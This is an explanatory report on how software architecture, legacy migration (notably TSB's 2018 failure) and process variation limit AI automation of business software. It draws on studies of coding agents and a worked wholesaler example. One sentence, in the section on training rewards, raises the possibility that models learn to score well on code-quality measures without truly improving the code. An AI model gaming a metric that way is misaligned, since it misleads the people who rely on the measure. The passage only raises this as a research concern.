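- A larger program has more different parts, not more copies of the same part, and the parts interact.
- Successful programs attract new uses and outlive the machines they first ran on, so people keep changing them.
- Software has no natural shape. A floor plan shows an architect where two rooms clash, but a program needs several overlapping diagrams, for the flow of data, the order of events and so on.
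- A program has to fit other systems and institutions, whose differences are often arbitrary.

The last of these may matter most to the wholesaler. A better designer can simplify the firm's own software but cannot change the tax rules, the manufacturer's website or the contractor's preference for voicemail.

Brooks expected little from AI because he thought the hard part of building software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". AI at the time was mostly techniques such as speech recognition and programs that applied experts' rules of thumb. An AI that can question the sales director, propose a design and test it is also working on the essential difficulties, so the nine-tenths argument doesn't limit how much it could help. The argument does explain why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up whole projects.

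### Decay through change

Architecture work continues for as long as people use the system. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) studied 21 releases of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's large computers, and proposed several laws of how programs evolve. Two of these are that a system in use keeps changing until replacing it is cheaper, and that its structure becomes more disordered unless someone works specifically to prevent this.

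Belady and Lehman's data also suggest a limit to how fast a large system can safely grow. OS/360 grew by more than about 400 modules in each of three releases. The first needed an unplanned clean-up release. The other two brought delays and disappointing performance, and one of them ended with the operating system splitting into at least two. Belady and Lehman warned that so few observations had to be interpreted with great care.

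By 1977, about 70% of American spending on programs went to maintenance, according to *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980), which counted improvements as well as repairs. Lehman thought the need for change was permanent because many programs become part of the activity they model and alter it, according to a 2020 blog summary of the same title. If the wholesaler's agents accept orders at midnight, contractors will start ordering then, and the morning loading schedule will no longer fit. A reader's comment on the summary objects that Lehman had very little data and kept rewording the laws.

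Cheap code could speed up architectural decay, since firms will make more changes, but it also makes the decay cheaper to repair. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2026), a review of 284 studies, found that methods of detecting decay are mature, while methods of reversing it are scattered and much less settled. A firm without human workers would need AI that can detect and reverse decay indefinitely, because otherwise its software would slowly become too tangled to change.

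### Legacy systems and how firms replace them

After decades of such changes, a firm has a legacy system. The firm keeps it partly because other programs depend on it, but also because it works on most days and contains rules that exist nowhere else. The cost of keeping it is spread over many years, whereas a replacement costs a lot at once and may fail, so a manager who postpones replacing it usually looks prudent.

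The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems, both modern and legacy. In the United Kingdom, the government's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. Systems were ageing faster than departments replaced them, unless the rise only reflects better counting.

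Replacing a legacy system usually involves five stages, which can overlap:

1. Discovery. Staff or consultants list what the old system does, including things nobody remembers asking for. At the wholesaler, someone would have to find out why the software adds a charge to every order from one postcode.
2. Redesign. The firm decides which of these behaviours to keep and makes the architecture decisions for the new system.
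3. Data migration. Programmers match each old field to a new one, remove duplicates, write programs that extract and convert the records, and rehearse the transfer.
4. Parallel running. Both systems process the same orders, and people or programs compare the results.
5. Switching over. The firm moves all its work at once or one group of customers at a time, preferably with a way back.

AI can shorten the first three stages a good deal because reading old code and writing conversion programs is mostly thinking, though discovery also depends on what people remember. Parallel running depends on the calendar, because the wholesaler can compare only one monthly statement run per month and can check the year-end accounts only at the end of a year.

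### The TSB migration of 2018

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems under a contract that could run until 2024. Outside advisers recommended that TSB eventually take a copy of those systems. But in 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, expecting to save about £160 million a year by moving it to Sabadell's own platform, Proteo. Sabadell had moved seven banks to Proteo before but had never adapted it for the British market. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) in which the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB, the British version required 221 applications, only 69 of which already existed in Proteo. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, relied on 85 other suppliers to deliver the British version.

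Managers drew up the first plan by working backwards from a deadline at the end of 2017. TSB wrote about 150 documents describing what the platform had to do, and intended to finish them by December 2015. It was still working on them in March 2016, when it adopted a master plan that kept the November 2017 date. In September 2017 TSB decided it needed a new plan. Nine days later it announced it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved the new plan.

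The delays left less time for testing, which came last. Tests that should have run one after another ran at the same time, and the last ones ended the day before the decision to go ahead. The platform used two data centres, both serving customers at once, so that either could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the weeks before the migration it agreed to SABIS's proposal to test only one. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, found that TSB made this decision informally, did not document it and did not treat it as a risk. The board had a 972-page memo on readiness, but nobody had escalated the decision to test only one data centre.

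TSB was worried about disrupting services already running on the new platform. Tech Monitor, citing an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that TSB had no separate environment for performance tests. TSB lowered its targets after internet banking failed to handle the original load.

TSB chose to move nearly all its customer data in one weekend. A staged move would have cost more, and customers with several products might not have seen them all in one place. But after the single move, TSB had no practical way to return to the Lloyds platform. Computer Weekly reports that Slaughter and May criticised TSB for choosing this "big bang" approach without fully understanding the risks.

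The migration took place on 20–22 April 2018. The data transfer worked, and TSB (2019) says that every account was correct to the penny, but the services that used the data failed. On Sunday evening some customers could see other people's finances, usually those of relatives, and TSB took digital banking offline. On Monday about 10% of internet banking login attempts succeeded. Customers telephoned instead, and those who got through to the automated system waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Others went to branches, where the software was also crashing.

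TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. Up to 1.9 million customers had been unable to bank online, some for weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The bank had received 225,492 complaints by April 2019. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, put compensation, fraud and other expenses at £330 million. The two regulators later fined TSB a total of £48.65 million.

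Slaughter and May found that TSB's IT system was not ready for the 2018 migration (Credit Strategy, *TSB IT system “not ready” for 2018 migration, report finds*). TSB disagreed with parts of the review. It emphasised that the two data centres were configured differently in places, although the specification required them to be identical. It also cited nine successful rehearsals and transition events and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. The rehearsals were good preparation for moving the data, which moved correctly, but a pilot of that size could not show how the platform would handle 900,000 attempted logins in a day.

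### How much of the delay was coding

TSB's two-year master plan gave programmers five months, from May to September 2016, to build the main software and test its individual units. Testing the combined system, its capacity and the migrated data took up most of the following year. If AI had written all the code instantly, the plan would have shrunk from 24 months to about 19. This somewhat underestimates the role of coding, since programmers also have to fix the faults that testers find.

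The first delay was in making decisions, because nobody had made clear how much detail the 150 documents needed and managers repeatedly had to do more work on them. Late code probably caused some of the later delays, because a program can't be tested until it is written. Data migration needed long preparation but succeeded. Testing took the longest, and TSB cut it when time ran out.

Code played a larger part in the failure itself. The FCA attributes the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. IBM, which TSB called in to help, listed mostly capacity and configuration problems, though these were early hypotheses after three days of work (IBM, 2018). Software can easily compare the settings of two data centres, a tedious job for people, so a capable AI with access to both might well have found the mismatch. TSB would still have needed someone with the authority and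 willingness to postpone the migration.

### What the wholesaler must decide first

The wholesaler is much smaller than TSB, so its architecture decisions are simpler. Its clerks and managers now make many of these decisions case by case, often without noticing. Somebody has to make them before an agent is allowed to change stock, price and credit records.

| Decision | What may happen without it |
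|---|---|
| Which stock figure counts when the database has 46 valves and the shelf has 34 | The agent promises twelve valves that don't exist. |
| When an order reserves stock | Two agents sell the same valves. |
| Where the firm records agreed discounts, and who may add one | The agent charges a loyal customer the list price, or gives a discount that nobody approved. |
| When a price becomes final | The price rises between the order and the invoice, and the customer refuses to pay the difference. |
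| Whether undelivered orders count towards a credit limit | Three orders of £4,000 in one morning each pass the check against a limit of £10,000. |
| Which changes an agent may make alone, and up to what amount | One misheard voicemail raises a customer's limit tenfold. |
| What to undo when a later step fails | Valves stay reserved for an order that failed the credit check. |
| What the system records about each change | After a fault, nobody can tell which of last month's prices are wrong. |
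| Whether to build an interface to the old order system or let agents use the clerk's screen | A small change to the screen makes an agent type the quantity into the price box. |

An AI could draw up this list and suggest sensible answers in minutes, and it could write much of the code the same day. Some answers would need little discussion, but the owners may want to argue about the rule on undelivered orders, because it determines how much money the firm could lose if a contractor goes bankrupt. They would also have to wait for evidence that they had chosen well. If customers have 30 days to pay, the firm won't discover the first unpaid invoices under the new rule until a month after the first deliveries.

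## How well AI systems design and rebuild large software

Most measurements of AI's coding ability assess whether a program works, but not how hard it will be to change. They therefore provide little evidence of whether AI can design software architecture, even though it now writes nearly all of Anthropic's new code.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures the length of each task in its tests by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

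The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however one treated the uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are especially hard to time. In an earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

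These tasks also leave out much of what makes large software difficult. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. A two-hour task is one that a new employee with little background could finish in two hours, though someone who knew the code might need much less time.

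This is probably one reason why AI does worse inside companies. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with the companies' own records of how agents perform. For a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If the real horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI would close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. But Naam finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded in 69% of communication tasks but 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

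METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Software architecture has both problems. For example, a poor decision about how to store stock figures may do no harm until the firm opens a second warehouse.

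### Agents that extend their own code

Researchers can shorten this wait by introducing the changes quickly. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for 196 stages in total. An agent writes a program for the first stage without knowing what will come later, then has to extend its own code at each later stage, with no memory of having written it. In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that handles only Python at first and must handle five more languages by the end. An agent that has scattered assumptions about Python throughout its code then has a lot to rewrite.

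Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. One is structural erosion, which means that complexity piles up in a few functions (named pieces of a program that each do one job). They first calculate a "mass" for each function:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, and each added "if" creates another one. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the wholesaler's pricing program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions with 16 lines and a complexity of 4 each. The long function has a mass of 200 and the others have 16 each, so erosion is 200/360, or 56%. Erosion rises if an agent handles each new discount by adding another "if" to the long function.

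The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. The best one, based on GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. This standard is strict, because one early mistake can make all later stages count as failures. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests of the main functions described in the instructions, the best agent passed 67% of stages. Erosion rose during 77% of attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem.

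| Model | Stages that passed every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |

OpenAI's newer models wrote much cleaner code than its older ones, but Anthropic's newer models did not. The differences between the three Claude models are small compared with the variation from problem to problem, so they may be due to chance. Still, better models do not automatically write better-structured code. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may score differently.

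Asking for clean code reduced the initial erosion and verbosity, by about a third or more in the best cases, but the code then deteriorated as fast as before. The request also raised costs by 12% and slightly reduced the number of correct programs.

To compare this with human work, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and it deteriorated several times faster. The comparison is rough because most of those projects had maintainers who could refuse a messy change or spend a week tidying up, and nobody told the agents that more requests would follow.

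AI companies could also use the test's results as a training reward, which may help models learn to write code that is easier to change. GPT-5.5 needed an average of six minutes per stage, so testing a design through five rounds of changes takes about half an hour. However, models might learn to score well on these two measures without making their code easier to change.

That risk is real because nobody has shown that concentrated complexity is bad for agents. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had an agent add sixty business rules, one after another, to two versions of the same program. One version used the popular Spring framework, where a new rule normally goes inside an existing function. The other used OfficeFloor, where each rule becomes a new function that a separate file connects to the rest. Sagenschneider works on OfficeFloor and so has an interest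 in the result, but the concentrated Spring code did better on all three practical measures: comprehension, cost and time.

The finished programs had similar total complexity whatever the agent was told about structure, varying by 7% to 20% depending on how Sagenschneider measured it. The instructions mainly changed where the complexity was, and they moved it 2.7 to 10 times as much in the Spring version as in the OfficeFloor version. A firm could therefore settle part of the structure once, by choosing a framework that leaves agents little freedom, instead of repeating instructions in every request. In most comparisons, however, attempts to improve the structure made it more likely that at least one rule in the program failed its test, even though agents implemented each rule correctly more than 99% of the time.

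### Agents in real projects

These experiments leave out people, who normally review what an agent writes. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) studied 74 open-source Java projects whose developers had started to use coding agents and 77 similar projects with no sign of agents. It compared how the two groups changed over the same months, from half a year before adoption to half a year after, which removes the effect of anything that changed for all the projects at once.

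Larsen and Moghaddam counted "architectural smells", which are warning signs in the connections between a program's parts, such as a circular dependency, where two parts need each other and neither can be changed alone. After adoption, the code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison group, but the number of smells rose by only 1.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The number of smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%. They warn against calling this an improvement, because the same problems were spread over more code.

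Larsen and Moghaddam's result seems to conflict with an earlier study they cite, in which He and colleagues found that code complexity rose by 41% and automatic warnings about the code by 30% across 806 projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor. Both results can be true, because He and colleagues looked inside individual functions, whereas Larsen and Moghaddam looked at the connections between larger parts. Agents may write messy functions without damaging the overall architecture, at least while people review the changes. Six months is also a short time for an architecture to decay, and almost all the smells were circular dependencies, so the count is weak evidence about other kinds.

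To help agents follow the plan, many developers describe it in a context file, a page of instructions that the agent reads at the start of every session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked such files in 3,346 open-source projects. About 2.2% of their statements about where things are were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the introductory files written for people. When developers moved code, they corrected 61% of the statements that had become out of date, mostly at the same time as the move.

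Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were less reliable. Of 184 such rules, the code already broke 33 when they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. In the wholesaler's case, a file might state that only the pricing module may change a price, while an old script still changes prices every January. An agent would then find code that contradicts its instructions. Ghimire and Damian also found that changes made with an agent broke a rule in 0.29% of cases, compared with 0.16% for other changes, but there were only 14 violations in total, too few to show whether agents broke the rules more often than people did.

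Rules of this kind are easy to enforce, because an ordinary program can check them before it accepts any change. Ghimire and Damian wrote such a program for their study, but a program like this can't help with decisions that nobody has noticed. Sagenschneider describes work by Konrad and colleagues, who use the term "vibe architecting" for design decisions that agents make and nobody reviews as such. They showed that wording the same request differently can produce differently structured programs. For example, if the wholesaler's sales director asks for a list of customers' telephone numbers, one agent might read the numbers from the order system while another stores its own copy. Both lists are correct on the first day, but the copy will be wrong as soon as a customer changes number, and the director has no reason to look at how the agent made the list.

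### Rebuilding old systems

An agent that rebuilds a legacy system has a working example to copy, because the old software already does much of what the firm needs. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, tested this on an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system for shopping malls. ERP systems handle a firm's orders, stock, accounts and staff records. This one was more than twenty years old, had over 200 clients and was written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008.

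Alves, the engineer who maintained the system, chose twelve features totaling about 36,000 lines of code. For each one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 received the old code, a template for the new program and a description of the intended architecture. It had one attempt, with no human corrections. It took 4 minutes and 54 seconds per feature on average, or about an hour for all twelve. A simple feature cost $1.66 and a complex one $10.28.

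Before the test, Alves went through the old code by hand and listed 331 business rules and database operations. The new features reproduced 70% of the old behaviour overall.

| Complexity of the feature | Number of features | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% |
| Medium | 4 | 81% |
| High | 2 | 47% |

The simple features were mostly screens for adding and editing records, such as colours or units of measure. The complex ones were a calculation of water and energy use and a process for approving purchases through several levels of management. These two had 130 of the 331 rules and operations, so at a 47% success rate an engineer would have to find and repair about 69 of them. Because the agent had only one attempt, we can't tell from the experiment how long the repairs would take or how many the agent could have made itself. Alves also compiled the list of rules, which a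 firm without such an engineer would find difficult.

AI can help list the rules in old software. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a system in which one agent extracts the rules from old code, another turns them into a formal specification, a third writes the new program and a fourth tests it. In tests on eight invented examples of telecoms and banking software, the specifications contained 92.3% of the correct rules, but the new programs passed only about 23% of the tests of correct behaviour. Programs produced by a single request to the same model passed 12.4%.

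These success rates are out of date because they come from GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. When Ahmed and Galib repeated the experiment with stronger models, a single request worked better than their four-agent system, so elaborate arrangements of agents may be a temporary aid for weak models. The written list of rules is still useful because a bank's auditors can read it. Ahmed and Galib recall a telecoms system whose translated version ran without errors but had lost an exemption for suspended accounts that the original had applied for fifteen years.

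Translation works much better when good tests already exist. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) used agents to translate programs into Python from COBOL, a 1959 language that many banks still use. The translated programs passed 96–97% of tests. But the programs came from an official suite for checking COBOL systems, so each had a full set of tests with known answers, which the wholesaler's order system lacks.

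A firm without tests can check a new program against the old one by giving both the same inputs and comparing the results. This also deals with what *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) calls "broken-as-usual" behaviour, a fault in the old program that everyone has adapted to. Suppose the wholesaler's software has always rounded discounts down by mistake, and the accounts department adds a correction each month. If the new program rounds properly and the department keeps adding the correction, the accounts will be wrong.

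Ferenczi and colleagues, who work at American Express, automated the comparison for programs translated from COBOL to Java. Their method has four steps:

1. The software replaces databases and other outside systems with imitations, so that both programs can run on ordinary computers.
2. Six search methods look for inputs that make the old program take paths it has not taken before.
3. When the search gets stuck, an AI agent proposes the same small change to both programs to open up a blocked path.
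4. An ordinary program runs both versions and keeps the change only if it reaches new code and the results still match.

The process ran for hours without supervision. On an internal program, the tests reached 91.9% of the branches (the possible outcomes of each decision in the code), and the two versions agreed in every accepted test. The remaining 8% or so of branches went untested, and the largest of the three programs had only about 4,100 lines.

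This could shorten parallel running considerably, because a firm could replay several years of past orders overnight instead of waiting for new ones. But it would not have prevented the failure at TSB, because a test that uses imitations of the data centres cannot detect faults in how the real ones are configured. The other three studies also avoided this part of the work, and Alves and colleagues kept the old database to avoid migrating any data.

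### From code to finished software

Coding does not appear to be the main thing holding up software projects. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

The speed-up formula can explain this gap. If coding originally took about 36% of the time, making it 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else would make releases 1.3 times as frequent. That share is plausible, though TSB's plan gave the main programming stage only about a fifth. Some of the extra code may also have gone into larger releases or discarded experiments.

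*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on Cursor, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes were not obviously faulty. It is weaker evidence about architecture, because firms reverse a change when it breaks something, and a poor structure may break nothing for years. The doubling may also overstate the increase in output, because developers can split the same work into smaller pull requests.

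AI companies show a similar gap between progress on individual tasks and progress across the whole company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a report by METR, which spent more than two months examining internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls little weight, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company as much.

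OpenAI reports a similar result from a survey of its researchers, who said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep their coding agents. If they are right, agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. That would be a very large effect across an entire research organisation, and much larger than the 30% rise in releases. Researchers at these companies can also start using a new tool the day they finish it, whereas a bank has to test it first and train its branch staff.

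### Is a project more than its tasks?

This evidence might describe a temporary stage, because if time horizons keep doubling, AI will eventually manage tasks the length of whole projects. But former Google Docs engineer Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that large projects need skills that small ones hardly use.

Newman compares two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, fixing problems as they appeared, and each could keep the entire system in mind. Scalyr, a service for analysing computer logs, took about 100 person-years. Its engineers couldn't fix faults one at a time across thousands of servers, so they had to look for a pattern in a month of problems and find one change that would fix a whole group of them. After Scalyr lost its largest customer, the team spent months deciding what to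 build next. Newman thinks the habits that worked for Google Docs would have been harmful at Scalyr.

He also points out that an engineer who finishes a task has learned something about the system, and that twenty such small lessons may eventually lead to a new design. If a separate agent does each task and then loses its memory, those lessons are lost. Agents can write notes for each other, and context files already do some of this. Ghimire and Damian's findings suggest that such notes are good at recording where things are. It is much harder to write down a vague suspicion that the whole design is wrong.

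When Newman wrote his essay in 2025, the time horizon was about two hours. He estimated that AI would reach 100-person-year projects around 2035 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in the early 2030s if it doubled every four. Progress since then has been close to the faster rate. The table repeats his calculation with late-2026 figures and adds a two-person-year project, which might be enough for the wholesaler.

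| Starting point | Doubling time | 2 person-years | 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, half of attempts succeed (METR's tests) | 3.6 months | 2029 | 2030 |
| 27 hours, half of attempts succeed (METR's tests) | 7 months | 2031 | 2034 |
| 16 minutes, 80% succeed (real work at OpenAI) | 3.6 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 16 minutes, 80% succeed (real work at OpenAI) | 7 months | 2034 | 2038 |

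Newman warned against taking such dates too seriously, since they extend a single trend far beyond what researchers have tested. But they show where people disagree. Going from two person-years to 100 takes fewer than six doublings, so on a steady trend it adds between one and four years. If Newman is right that big projects need new skills, the trend should slow at about that scale. Nobody can check this yet, because even the longest horizon measured so far is less than a week of human work.

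A reader of the essay objected that most AI research projects last only three or four months and divide easily into parts, so AI could do them much sooner. The same may be true of many business programs. The wholesaler needs an order system that works and someone can change, which is a much smaller job than building Scalyr. A large bank's platform, with hundreds of applications from dozens of suppliers, is at least as hard as Newman's example.

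### A rebuild of the wholesaler's order system

Suppose the wholesaler's old order system has 300,000 lines of code. At the pace of the shopping mall study, an agent would write a first version of the replacement in about eight hours, or less if several agents shared the work. Agents could also list the rules in the old code, propose three or four designs, and run past orders through the old and new systems to compare the results.

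Suppose a company's old software adds a charge to every order from one postcode. AI systems would soon find the charge and could prove that the new version adds it too. But unless a programmer left a comment, the code doesn't contain the reason for it. The charge might have been added to cover a bridge toll that ended ten years ago, or it might be part of an agreement with a customer. Someone has to ask what it is for, and someone with authority has to decide whether to keep it.

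A person who knows the business would need to check the complicated rules carefully, such as how credit limits interact with undelivered orders. The delay from this checking will probably shrink fairly quickly. The agent in the shopping mall study had only one attempt at each feature, and it could find and correct many of its own mistakes if it compared its work with the old system.

How well the design will hold up after several years of changes is much less certain. If agents become good enough at rewriting code, a messy pricing function will no longer be hard to change, so it will no longer be an architectural problem. The customer records and the order format that the wholesaler has agreed with its manufacturer would still be hard to change, because other people and firms depend on them.

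## Why firms do the same work differently, and what standardisation costs

An unexplained charge, such as one on orders from a single postcode, usually began as a sensible solution to a particular problem. Firms accumulate such solutions over decades, so two wholesalers with the same catalogue and software may handle identical orders differently. Standardisation means making different people, departments or firms do the same work in the same way and record it in the same form. It makes automation much cheaper, but someone has to find the differences first, and some of them are worth keeping.

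### Where the differences come from

Many differences are local deals, such as the heating contractor's telephone discount. Others come from mergers. If the plumbing wholesaler bought a smaller rival ten years ago, the rival's old branch may still number its customers in its own way and send invoices weekly instead of with each delivery. Laws add steps for only some goods, so a fitting that touches drinking water may need a certificate that a radiator valve doesn't. Customers' requirements also differ. A hospital may refuse any invoice that lacks its order number, while a plumber who works alone doesn't use order numbers.

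Workers also create variation when they work around a procedure that doesn't fit the job. Suppose an old order system has room for only one address per customer. When a contractor wants a delivery sent to a building site, the clerks type the site's address into the comments box, and the dispatcher knows to look there. This works so well that nobody asks for a second address field. An agent that uses only the address field will send the order to the contractor's office.

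### What a written procedure leaves out

In 1979 a researcher at Xerox recorded the conversations of staff in a large corporation's accounting office to find out how they really paid suppliers. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, sets out the official procedure in seven steps:

1. The purchasing office issues an order and sends copies to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office.
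2. The accounting office puts its copy in a temporary file.
3. The receiving department marks off the items as they arrive and sends the accounting office a copy.
4. The supplier's invoice arrives, and a clerk matches it with the order and the receiving record.
5. The clerk checks prices, quantities, tax and account numbers.
6. If everything agrees, the office prepares the payment.
7. The clerk files the documents with a copy of the cheque.

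A supplier sent an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order and said it was the last bill. The office's copy of the order was missing. All eight items had arrived, but the files showed payments only for items 3 and 8. Items 1, 2, 4 and 5 seemed unpaid, yet the supplier wasn't asking for that money. A program that followed the seven steps would have stopped at the fourth.

The clerk and a supervisor searched the files until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only a second page. It charged $117 in tax, far too much for item 8 alone. The missing first page must have listed the other four items, so the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to ask the supplier for that page and to promise payment for items 6 and 7 in return. With the page in the file, the records would look as if the work had gone through the seven steps in order. Suchman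 doesn't regard this as faking, because the staff used the procedure as a description of what the records should end up showing and worked out for themselves how to get there.

Suchman presented this single case as suggestive. However, the office's rules were unusually explicit because outside auditors could inspect its files at any time. Offices with looser rules may depart from them even more. Fikes and Henderson (1980), also at Xerox, had argued that office procedures differ in kind from computer programs because staff have to plan and solve problems as they go. Suchman concluded that fully automating such work was neither possible nor desirable. The case supports the narrower claim that software limited to the written steps will fail. It leaves open what an AI agent could do if it can work out what a tax figure implies.

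Much of the knowledge the staff used was tacit. Some of it is easy to put into words, but nobody has done so. The wholesaler's sales director, for example, could dictate the contractor's discount in a minute. Some is hard to describe, such as a packer's feel for how much padding a box of taps needs. Often people can explain what they know only when a case calls for it. The accounting clerk explained the tax discrepancy clearly, but would probably not have mentioned missing pages to a consultant who asked a week earlier how the office paid its bills. Suchman relied on recordings partly because people tidy up their work when they describe it in interviews.

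### Measuring variation

Process mining reconstructs workflows from the records that computer systems already keep. It starts with an event log, in which each line gives one event's activity, time and case. A case is one run through the workflow, which at the wholesaler means one order.

| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Order 7001 | Enter order | Monday 08:05 |
| Order 7002 | Enter order | Monday 08:11 |
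| Order 7001 | Check credit | Monday 08:20 |
| Order 7001 | Pick goods | Monday 10:30 |
| Order 7002 | Pick goods | Monday 10:45 |

The software groups the lines by order and sorts each group by time. Order 7001 becomes "enter order, check credit, pick goods", and order 7002 becomes "enter order, pick goods". Each distinct sequence is a process variant, so this log has two cases and two variants. If order 7003 follows the same steps as order 7001, there will be three cases but still two variants. The software then counts the cases in each variant and draws a map of the routes that orders take.

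The log has no entry for a credit check on order 7002 and doesn't include a reason. The customer may have paid in advance, or the clerk may have forgotten to check. The clerk may also have glanced at the balance without recording it, in which case the two orders went through the same steps.

A multinational paint and coatings company released the purchasing records of some of its 60 subsidiaries for a yearly contest in process mining. According to *BPI Challenge 2019*, the official description of the data, the log has 1,595,923 events in 251,734 cases, or about six events per case. Each case is one line of a purchase order. In these events, 607 people and 20 automated accounts carried out 42 kinds of activity.

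Even on paper, the company had four ways of handling a purchase:

- The value of the order, the goods received and the invoice must all match, and the invoice comes after the goods.
- The same three values must match, but the invoice may come first. The system then blocks it until the goods arrive.
- Only the order and the invoice must match, because nobody records a delivery.
- The supplier's goods are on consignment, and a separate process handles the invoices.

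The number of events per case also varies a lot. A year's rent can be a single order line with twelve receipts and twelve invoices, while a line for transport services can have hundreds of receipts. If the only rule for the rent is that invoices never outnumber receipts at any point, the twelve receipts and twelve invoices can occur in 208,012 different sequences. A simple count would treat each sequence as a separate variant, though they all follow the same rule.

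A count of variants can therefore greatly exaggerate how many rules a firm needs. It can also hide work, because an event log would record the search for the missing page in Suchman's accounting office only as an invoice followed, some time later, by a payment. Process mining is good at finding where someone should ask questions, and is much faster than interviewing every clerk.

### Why rare variants seldom repay the work

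Each variant that a firm automates in the traditional way needs a software rule, a test that the rule works, and someone responsible for noticing when the rule is out of date. The firm spends about the same on these whether the variant occurs ten times a day or once a year.

Suppose the wholesaler handles 20,000 orders a year. Automating a variant costs £2,000 up front and £400 a year afterwards, or £4,000 over five years. Each automated order saves £5 of a clerk's time.

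| Kind of variant | Number of variants | Orders a year for each | Share of all orders | Five-year saving for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4 | 3,500 | 70% | £87,500 |
| Occasional | 20 | 200 | 20% | £5,000 |
| Rare | 160 | 10 | 8% | £250 |
| One-off | 400 | 1 | 2% | £25 |

The firm should automate the 24 common and occasional variants, which make up 90% of orders, because this would cost £96,000 and save £450,000. Automating the other 560 would cost £2.24 million and save £50,000, so clerks will handle those 2,000 orders a year.

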